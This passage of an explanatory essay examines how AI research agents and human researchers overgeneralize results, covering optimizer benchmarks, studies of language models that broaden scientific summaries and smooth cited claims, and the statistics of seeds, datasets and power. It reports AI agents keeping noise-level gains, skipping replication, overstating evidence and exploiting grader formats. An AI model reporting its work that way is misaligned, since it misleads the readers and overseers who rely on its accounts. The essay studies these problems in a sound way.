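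Even this may be too generous, because Safdar and Saadeldin picked the three reversals from a much longer list of experiments. The Mixup comparison is also inexact, because the agent switched off Mixup together with a related technique on CIFAR-10 but added a mild form of Mixup alone on CIFAR-100. A later test of light Mixup on CIFAR-10 did lower the score by 0.27 points, which is consistent with the reversal. The evidence on drop path is less clear, because later in the CIFAR-10 stage the agent brought back a little of it in two changes, which gained 0.04 and 0.03 points, and kept both.

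According to the experiment log, the agent kept 35 changes, 13 of which had raised accuracy by 0.1 points or less. Many of these small gains were probably noise on the original dataset, which would be enough to explain their failure to carry over to new ones.

The reversals can't show that model size was the cause either, because the dataset, the model size and parts of the training procedure changed together, as Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge. To separate them, the agent would have had to train the small model on CIFAR-100 or the large one on CIFAR-10. Some agent-found settings do carry over to larger models, as Karpathy's did when he doubled the number of layers.

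The agent's behavior when it moved to the larger model is better documented. It kept its CIFAR-10 settings and needed several experiments to correct them. It began to check them only after a human told it to tune the training again at the new scale. Elsewhere Safdar and Saadeldin credit the agent itself with a habit of re-exploring its settings after such a change, but because a human gave that instruction, the run can't show what the agent would have done unprompted.

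The agent's brief also listed tests with several seeds among the possible directions, but the agent never proposed one. One long run by one agent doesn't show how common this omission is, but it does suggest that listing replication as an option may not be enough when the loop advances only by finding higher scores.

### Speed-ups that shrink with size

Human researchers have the same difficulty, and the best-documented case concerns optimizers. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training examples into a change in the weights. Most language models use one called AdamW, and since 2023 many papers have announced replacements that train up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten of them. (The first author is Kaiyue Wen of Stanford, not Jiaxin Wen of the Anthropic studies.)

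They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, with different amounts of data. To measure a new optimizer's speed-up, they worked out how AdamW's loss falls as the data grow, then used this to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss. If the new optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

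The best optimizer trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, well short of 2 times, and at 1.2 billion weights the speedup had shrunk to about 1.1 times. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer improved the models' scores on standard tests. After the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent on ten tests, and Muon, one of the strongest newer optimizers, averaged 66.98 percent.

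Much of the original exaggeration came from weak baselines. Several papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW at a learning rate (which controls how far each step changes the weights) taken from an older recipe. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Extra seeds would not have helped, because every baseline run would have used the same poor setting.

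The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training data. Muon was best when models trained on a standard amount of data for their size, but two other optimizers overtook it at eight times that amount. An agent that tested several model sizes with only the standard amount would have found Muon consistently best and missed the change.

The shrinking advantage may be partly due to tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights with Muon and two similar optimizers. The speed-up stayed near 1.4 at every size when they adjusted the learning rate and another setting, weight decay, by rules that depend on the network's width, but it quickly vanished when they scaled the settings incorrectly.

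Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly scaled settings explain most of the disagreement in this field, where one group had found a steady twofold gain for Muon and others had found a declining gain. Such settings may have affected the earlier study by Wen, Hall and colleagues, who tuned every optimizer thoroughly up to about 500 million weights but used a formula to predict the best settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models. They describe fully checking the prediction at that size only for AdamW. If the formula was slightly less accurate for Muon, the comparison would have favored AdamW.

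Slight errors can obscure a speed-up, because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. Qiu and colleagues use an estimate that a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in computing power, so a 1.1-fold speed-up changes loss by only about half a percent. Loss varied by a similar amount between seeds in the small language models of *Slicing and Dicing*. Researchers therefore need to control both tuning and noise well to tell whether an advantage of this size has survived.

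A method that stops working on a larger model may have depended on the smaller size, or it may only need new settings. The same doubt applies to the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, since it might have worked with a better way of questioning the model. An agent can reduce this doubt by retuning both the method and the baseline at each size, but few budgets allow this for large models.

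Extrapolating from smaller models is a poor substitute for testing larger ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but Qiu and colleagues saw no sign of Muon declining relative to AdamW at sizes up to 1.4 billion. Before either study came out, Moonshot AI had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. That shows the optimizer can work at this size, but not how much faster it is than AdamW, because there was no matching AdamW run.

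## How a narrow result becomes a general sentence

An agent has to run more experiments to find out whether a method works on other data and larger models, but it can claim that the method does just by leaving out a few words. In a results table, every number appears next to the dataset and model it came from. The agent then summarizes the table in the discussion, the discussion in the abstract, and the whole paper in a title of about ten words, and at each step it can drop the mention of which dataset or model was tested.

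### Four edits to one abstract

Suppose the agent with the two training recipes tests its models on six reading-comprehension datasets instead of one. Recipe B, which shows the model the easy examples first, wins on four of them. An accurate abstract could read:

> We trained a 150-million-weight language model once with each recipe. The model whose training began with easy examples scored higher on four of six reading-comprehension datasets.

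The table widens the main sentence one edit at a time, and each row keeps the edits above it.

| Edit | Main sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Drop the quantifier | The 150-million-weight model that saw easy examples first scored higher on reading-comprehension datasets. |
| Change past tense to present | A 150-million-weight model that sees easy examples first scores higher on reading-comprehension datasets. |
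| Replace the tested model with its class | Language models that see easy examples first score higher on reading comprehension. |
| Turn the difference into advice | Developers should show language models the easy examples first. |

Without "four of six", the reader can't tell that B lost on two datasets. Changing from past to present tense turns a description of runs that took place into a claim about what generally happens. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist, gave UC Santa Cruz (2019) an example from her field: "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" becomes "What 5-year-olds do". The present tense also leaves no natural place for "once with each recipe". The advice goes furthest beyond the result, because it assumes that the gain is worth its cost and that other developers' models resemble this one.

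Linguists call a sentence like "Language models that see easy examples first score higher" a generic. It describes a category without specifying how many of its members the description covers, which makes it hard to refute. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, discusses the sentence "birds lay eggs", which is true although fewer than half of all birds do. Similarly, finding one language model that does worse with easy examples first (recipe B) would not clearly disprove the generic, but finding one dataset in the table where B didn't win would disprove "B won on all six datasets".

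Human researchers who evaluate AI often test particular models but state conclusions about the whole class. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state conclusions about AI as a category. Before statistical correction, the odds of this wording rose by 23 percent with each year of publication. They describe a made-up but typical case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. *Frontier Lag* did not check whether the broader conclusions were wrong, and some may well be true.

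### Ten models summarize published research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models make these edits. They had ten models write 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. All 100 full articles reported clinical studies.

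They coded a text as generalized if at least one of its statements about results was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that a drug had beaten a placebo at two doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Two experts did the coding, and an independent researcher who didn't know where the texts came from recoded 100 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.95.

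Overall, the models' summaries had twice the odds of being generalized as the original abstracts, where the odds are the number of generalized texts divided by the number of other texts. All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalized.

| Model | Generalized, simple request | Generalized, request for accuracy | Odds compared with originals |
|---|---|---|---|
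| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 39 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 3.2 |

The last column comes from a regression that also adjusts for the request, the temperature and repeated tests. For the older models, the regression includes the other 100 abstracts. Odds make the differences look larger than they are. The odds of a text being generalized were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 as for the originals, but LLaMA 3.3 wrote about four and a half times as many generalized texts.

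Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more often than the original texts and that no Claude model did. That conclusion is shaky for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote 40 generalized summaries, while ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, wrote 41. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither meets the stricter 0.025 threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis.

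When the request included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a generalized summary were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. DeepSeek's count of generalized summaries nearly doubled, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Length, which the regression does not adjust for, could be a simpler explanation. One broad statement makes a summary count as generalized, so if the request produced longer summaries, the models had more chances to include one.

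For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that human experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But these experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might overgeneralize more. The comparison included no Claude models.

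Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary's wording was broader than the source's, not whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" therefore counts as much as one that turned a single trial into advice. Utrecht University's announcement of the work, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". That figure is the share of LLaMA 3.3's summaries that were broader than the source when the model was asked for accuracy, whether or not they were inaccurate.

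Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing the ten models in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026. In their tests, newer models mostly generalized more than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting how current models behave.

### Research agents and the sources they cite

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, in which agents search for documents and write long reports with citations. The study examined what the agents said about other people's findings, and the agents ran no experiments of their own.

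Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim "smoothed" when it is drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader overall than the evidence warrants. A fact-checker that looks for one supporting source would pass many such claims.

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing by using language models to extract a report's main conclusions and search the full text of every document the report cites. One model looks for passages that support a conclusion, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. The program groups the passages by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading, and 4 or more as severe.

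They tested seven systems on four collections of research questions. These are the results for the largest collection, ResearcherBench:

| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55% | 12% |
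| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Results on the other collections were similar. On each one, every system had at least 22 percent of its conclusions at 3 or more. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for science summaries because it stayed closest to the originals, but here both Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT models. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the recommendation was based on one task and one generation of models, and it did not hold here.

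Some smoothed claims extended a result beyond its setting. One report said that models built on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters, but its sources showed an advantage only for some image models in particular comparisons. Other claims used phrases such as "definitively proves" about questions that were still open. Agents also combined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. One report cited three techniques that each make a model more efficient to run and concluded that using all three would keep a very large model fast. A research agent that tests three changes in separate runs could easily make the same mistake with its own results.

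Questions that presuppose a winner, such as "Which of these two approaches is more promising, and why?", tended to produce more smoothing. Many machine-learning experiments start from such a question.

The exact percentages depend on a fairly subjective scale. Two people scored 73 of the claims and gave the same score to 58 percent, though they were within one point on 96 percent. The judge agreed with one of them about as well as they agreed with each other. However, that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the claims the judge had scored that high. Unless the judge missed a similar number of bad claims, the shares in the table are too high. The comparison between systems is more reliable, because the same judge scored all of them.

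### Where the habit might come from

Models that make overbroad claims while writing can often recognize them when asked to check. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether research questions had already been studied. He built many of the questions by changing several core parts of a published study, such as its method or setting. In 138 cases, three of the models said a cited paper nearly answered such a question, although it differed in several of these parts. When the same models checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 120 of the 138 claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about closer papers, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

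Models may have learned to write this way from human papers. *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) found generics in 89 percent of 1,149 psychology articles. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) found them in 46 percent of 533 medical studies. Studies with broader conclusions did not have larger samples or samples from more countries, so the broad wording seems to have had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Generics appeared in 77 percent of the articles in *The Lancet* but only 12 percent of those in *JAMA*, which tells authors to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled.

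The summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected fit this explanation better than they point out. Their tables show that 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals were already generalized, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With a simple request, the four older models wrote between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of the science abstracts, so they hardly changed the rate there. Nearly all of the increase came from the medical abstracts. That is what one would expect if the models wrote every summary in the style of an average scientific paper, whatever the style of the original. (With 88 already generalized, there was also little room for an increase.)

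Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though. Companies train their models on much of the same published text, yet LLaMA 3.3 generalized 89 medical abstracts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalized 31, so something in the later training must differ.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training for helpfulness makes models overgeneralize. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, so if people prefer confident and widely applicable answers, models will learn to leave out a result's limits. As support, Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a research preview, generalized less than most other new models. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one model and a preview may have had plenty of such training.

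Evidence on readers' preferences is mixed. In a psychology study by DeJesus and colleagues (abstract reproduced in *Recently in the sister blog*, 2020), 1,578 students and online workers judged findings more important when they were worded generically. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form. On a five-point scale, people and models together rated hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than generics, but past-tense ones 0.05 points more credible. Asked how best to report a finding, 64 percent of the people who chose an option preferred "this study suggests", and 6 percent preferred the generic. Training a model on preferences like these would do little to encourage generics.

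ChatGPT-5, however, chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 chats, sometimes giving the reason that hedging could "dilute the message" for non-experts. This habit may come from training for helpfulness, but a model's stated reason is not good evidence of how it acquired a habit. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic in only 2 of 50 chats, although an earlier DeepSeek model often generalized in its summaries. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would have one model summarize the same papers before and after helpfulness training.

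A preference for impressive claims can't explain every case either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent that declared a whole kind of detector impossible had already dropped its more attractive claims.

Agents that work for hours or days may also lose the details of their own experiments. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, a process called context compaction. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent then can't tell which entries in the summary it observed and which the summarizing model inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. These were failures to complete a task, not overbroad papers, but an agent could also report an inference as an observation in a paper.

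Repeated rewriting also removes doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) follows medical texts through several rounds of paraphrasing by language models. In one report, the wording about small amounts of fluid around the lungs changed from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present". An agent's note that recipe B may help with longer passages could lose its "may" in the same way after a few compactions.

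*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that on most tests an agent can recover much of what compaction discards by rereading its own work. A research agent usually still has its configuration files and results on disk when it writes the paper, so it could check how many seeds it ran.

In the smoothing study, Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent. Luna relied mostly on search excerpts, half of which were shorter than about 600 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then tested whether having the full text would help. They put the cited documents into the agents' prompts, added instructions to match claims to the evidence, or did both.

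| Condition | Luna: conclusions scored 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Missing detail therefore explains part of the smoothing, but agents that had every cited document in front of them still smoothed many conclusions. The same goes for the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, which had the complete abstract in the prompt and dropped its limits anyway. Loss of detail probably adds to a habit that has other causes. (How well such instructions work as a remedy for agents' own papers is a question for later.)

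### When readers supply the limits

Some generics do no harm. Lemeire cites a physics paper titled "Gravitational Mass Carried by Sound Waves", whose result physicists can state as "sound waves carry gravitational mass". The result follows from theory and covers all sound waves, so a quantifier would add nothing. Social psychologists won't take the paper title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" to mean that every American does, because they know that such studies compare averages. Lemeire adds that a generic lets researchers agree on a broad fact while its exact conditions are still unknown.

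Machine-learning titles work similarly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* is a bare generic, and Zyskind's main tests covered six systems. Specialists will assume the title refers to the leading models of late 2026, and the abstract gives the number he tested.

This only works if readers know the field. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points on the five-point scale. But they seem more likely to have distrusted the broad claim than to have read the missing limits into it. If they had read the limits in, they would have rated the generic and past-tense versions about the same, and they distinguished between the two more sharply than laypeople did. Other scientists did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were only 20 of them.

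ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, rated the generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. The rated conclusions came from psychology and medicine, so the models may read machine-learning papers differently. But agents increasingly read one another's work, as they do in the Station environment that Du and Chung studied. If they also interpret generics this broadly, an agent could take a sentence that a specialist would discount and build on a result from one dataset as if it held everywhere.

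## How many seeds, datasets and model sizes a general claim needs

A writer who wants to keep a claim general rather than narrow it needs more evidence. Extra seeds, datasets and model sizes each reduce a different uncertainty, so the number of runs needed depends on which of these the claim generalizes across.

### Seeds for a gain of a given size

Suppose an agent trains two methods n times each on one dataset, and single runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n runs then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), which is the standard error of the comparison.

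The usual rule is to announce a winner only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good methods differ by that much only 5 percent of the time. Now let one method be better by a true gain of δ. The observed difference scatters around δ, and one time in five it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below it. To detect the gain in four comparisons out of five (80 percent power), δ therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of seeds per method:

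n = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² × σ²/δ² = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that σ across seeds is about 5 points in RL on language models. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99, or 198 training runs for one comparison. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. In one caption, Verma calls a 5-point gain with three seeds defensible, but this must be a mistake, because the table above it rates the case only "suggestive" and, by the formula, three seeds would detect such a gain less than a quarter of the time.

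Experiments whose results vary less between runs need far fewer runs. For coding agents with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

The variance to use in the formula depends on what the claim is about. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or tools while the model's weights stay fixed. To claim that one finished prompt beats another, a researcher only has to test both enough times to average out the testing noise. A claim that one *method of writing prompts* beats another requires running each method from the start several times, because every run produces a different prompt. The variance is then σ² + τ², where σ now stands for the testing noise alone and τ for the spread in true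 quality between those prompts.

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its closest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size takes 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark, but only 6 of the 171 results averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, the noisiest benchmark, comparing four methods with one run each would identify the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

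An error bar calculated from one run's test questions does not include τ. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own output, an error bar of this kind ran from 0.46 to 0.79 for one measure, while three training seeds gave values from 0.55 to 1.53.

An agent can also reduce the number of seeds it needs by lowering σ, because n depends on the square of σ. Verma found that training with weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as the standard version, which cut the required number from 56 to about 7. But the result then applies only to compressed training. A larger test set lowers σ without narrowing the claim.

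One seed may be enough when an experiment involves no training. Some systems generate text faster by having a small model guess several tokens ahead, and Verma measured how many of those guesses the large model accepts. One seed gave an uncertainty of about ±2 percentage points, because the measurement averaged over many prompts and hardly changed with temperature. Verma notes that the same argument does not justify using one seed to claim a 2-point gain from training.

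### What three seeds can show

The formula assumes that the agent knows σ, but in practice the agent has to estimate it from the spread of its own runs, written s. With few runs that estimate is poor, so statisticians replace the 1.96 in an interval with a larger number, 4.30 for three runs. The table gives the resulting 95 percent intervals for runs that follow a bell curve.

| Runs | Interval around the observed average | Interval for the true σ |
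|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | ± 0.5 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s |

If three runs have a spread of 5 points, the method's true average could be up to 12 points above or below the observed average. The last column also shows why Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with three seeds, could give only a very wide interval for the σ of their Greek model.

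Five seeds per algorithm can still show a difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same RL program on a simulated running animal in two groups of five seeds, and Welch's t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031). Such false positives should occur in 5 percent of comparisons. When Colas and colleagues repeatedly split runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, the rate was slightly above 5 percent with Welch's t-test and about 10 percent with the bootstrap, another common method.

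A small pilot can also make the main experiment too small. Colas and colleagues calculate that a comparison needs 17 seeds per method to detect a gain of 0.9σ. They test for a gain in one direction only, which takes slightly fewer seeds than the formula above. A pilot of five runs underestimates σ by 40 percent or more about one time in six. An error of that size reduces the calculated number to 7 seeds, and an experiment with 7 would miss the gain about half the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more in the main experiment than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10, which takes less compute but can underestimate the required number of seeds by a factor of more than three.

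In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how using only a few runs affects published rankings. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported only the median score across the games. That median remained very uncertain until there were 50 to 100 runs, and at least one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed.

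Since few groups can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every score. A program repeatedly draws runs at random for each game, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. They prefer this to labelling a result "significant" or "not significant", because readers often take "not significant" as proof that there is no effect. They also replace the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest, and so gives narrower intervals.

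"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues warn against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 20 runs. The findings are compatible because Colas and colleagues tested a single task, while ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores.

### Claims that nothing changed

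Agents also write that a change "makes no difference" when a test finds no significant effect. With few seeds, a test will usually find no significant effect whether or not there is a real difference. *Phantom Gains* therefore recommends stating the experiment's statistical power next to every null result.

To support a claim that two methods perform equally well, an agent has to choose a margin m, the largest difference it would still call negligible, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and m. If the methods really are equal, reaching 80 percent power takes about 17 × (σ/m)² seeds per method. With a σ of 5 points and a margin of 2 points, that is about 107 seeds per method, slightly more than it takes to detect a 2-point gain. Verma had once concluded from one seed that 4-bit training matched standard training in quality, but retracted the claim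 after checking older results against the formula.

Such a count is valid only if the runs are independent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 25 BERT language models, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned five times. The analysis includes only 25 of the 125 fine-tuned models, one from each pretrained model, because those fine-tuned from the same pretrained model resemble one another. If a research agent downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it with 16 seeds, its result may depend on something peculiar to that pretrained model.

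### More datasets or more seeds

Agarwal and colleagues' confidence intervals account only for variation between runs on the same 26 games, so they do not cover other games. A claim about new datasets also needs a term for variation between datasets.

Let the gain of a new method on dataset j in run k be

gain = Δ + dⱼ + eⱼₖ

where Δ is the average gain over all datasets of this kind, dⱼ is how much dataset j differs from that average, and eⱼₖ is the effect of chance in one comparison. Call the standard deviation of the dataset term σ_d and that of the chance term σ_s. (If the two methods' runs are independent, σ_s is √2 times the σ of a single run.) An agent that tests D datasets with S seeds each averages over D values of d and D × S values of e, so the variance of its average gain is

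σ_d²/D + σ_s²/(D × S)

The number of seeds appears only in the second term. Suppose σ_d is 2 points and σ_s is 1 point.

| Design | Comparisons | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 10 seeds | 10 | √(4 + 0.1) = 2.02 points |
| 1 dataset, unlimited seeds | unlimited | 2.00 points |
| 10 datasets, 1 seed each | 10 | √(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.71 points |
| 10 datasets, 10 seeds each | 100 | √(0.4 + 0.01) = 0.64 points |

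Spreading ten comparisons over ten datasets, instead of running them all on one, cuts the standard error by almost two thirds. Adding nine more seeds on each dataset then takes ten times as many comparisons and barely reduces the error further. But an agent still needs several seeds per dataset to identify which datasets the method works on.

An agent that uses only one dataset cannot detect variation between datasets. The value d₁ is the same in every run, so it shifts all the results equally and adds nothing to their spread. With σ_s = 1, ten seeds would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is correct for the gain on that dataset but more than six times too small for the gain on datasets in general. The agent needs at least two datasets to estimate σ_d at all, and an estimate from two or three datasets is as poor as an estimate of σ from two or three seeds.

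The same reasoning as for seeds gives the number of datasets needed to detect an average gain of δ:

D = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_d² + σ_s²/S)/δ²

With one seed per dataset and the values above, a 2-point gain needs 10 datasets and a 1-point gain needs 40. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) concludes that the 10 to 15 datasets in a typical comparison are probably too few, because performance varies so much between datasets.

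*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much seeds and test maps each add to the uncertainty of a result. Two small networks learned to fetch a red ball in a maze, one with a memory of earlier steps and one without. Over 30 seeds, the network with memory succeeded on 84.0 percent of 64 test maps and the other on 58.9 percent. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those 64 maps, but 178 if it covers new maps. Estimating the memoryless network's own success rate on new maps that precisely requires testing on more maps, however many seeds are run, because the choice of maps alone contributes about ±7 points.

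Using the same seeds for both networks barely reduced the number of runs needed in Reveron-Fonseca's study. Detecting a 10-point gap took 11 pairs of runs, compared with 12 by the formula for unpaired runs. That fits with Jordan's finding that runs soon diverge even when they share a seed.

The study also shows that replicating a result on more seeds and maps can confirm a gap without correcting the explanation for it. The 25-point gap held for nearly every seed and on new maps, but memory was not the main reason for it. Each attempt ended after 32 steps, and a network with memory can count steps. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size a clock, it succeeded on 91.7 percent of a fresh set of maps, compared with 95.0 percent for the network with memory.

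### When benchmarks can stand for a field

The dataset formula treats benchmarks as a random sample from a larger population. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues defend this view in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (2013) for methods that classify patients by their gene activity. A leukemia dataset and a breast-cancer dataset follow different statistical patterns, so even a perfect measurement of a method's performance on the first would reveal nothing about its performance on the second unless we assume the two are similar. Testing on several datasets can replace that assumption, but only if they represent the field the conclusion covers.

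The agent first has to define the field its claim covers. "Reading comprehension in English" might be specific enough, but "language tasks" is too vague for anyone to list its members. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest that researchers should then pick datasets at random within the field, before seeing any results. If a researcher deliberately chooses datasets where the measured genes vary independently, because the method assumes they do, the conclusion should be about such data, not gene-activity data in general.

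Machine-learning benchmarks rarely meet this standard. Researchers mostly use benchmarks that are already popular, partly because they are easy to score or because earlier methods showed progress on them. *SQBench* (2026), which tests how well agents complete office work, is unusually explicit about this. It lists among its limitations that its 220 tasks are not a representative sample of real work and that its results apply only to those tasks.

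Benchmarks are also related to one another. Ten reading-comprehension datasets may all draw their passages from Wikipedia, so a method that suits Wikipedia will do well on all ten. If 30 percent of σ_d² comes from features that the tested datasets share, that part of the variance does not shrink as D grows. In the example above, the standard error for ten datasets rises from 0.71 to 1.26 points, and it would not fall below 1.1 however many datasets from the same source were added.

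A grading flaw can affect every task in the same way. Zeng and colleagues examined gains of 10 to 40 points from rewritten prompts and notes, and found that adding one sentence usually reproduced most of the gain, often by supplying the answer format that the grader rewarded. After they repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Running the flawed evaluations with more seeds would still have shown large gains.

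An agent that cannot justify treating its benchmarks as a sample of a wider population can still make a sound claim about those benchmarks alone. For the statement "B beats A on these ten datasets", the ten datasets are the whole population, so the term for variation between datasets, σ_d²/D, drops out and only the noise between runs remains.

### What a trend across sizes supports

Model sizes need different treatment, because an effect may change steadily with size. Averaging results from many small models does not give the result for a large one. The agent has to fit a trend across sizes, and it needs enough of them to tell a good fit from a bad one.

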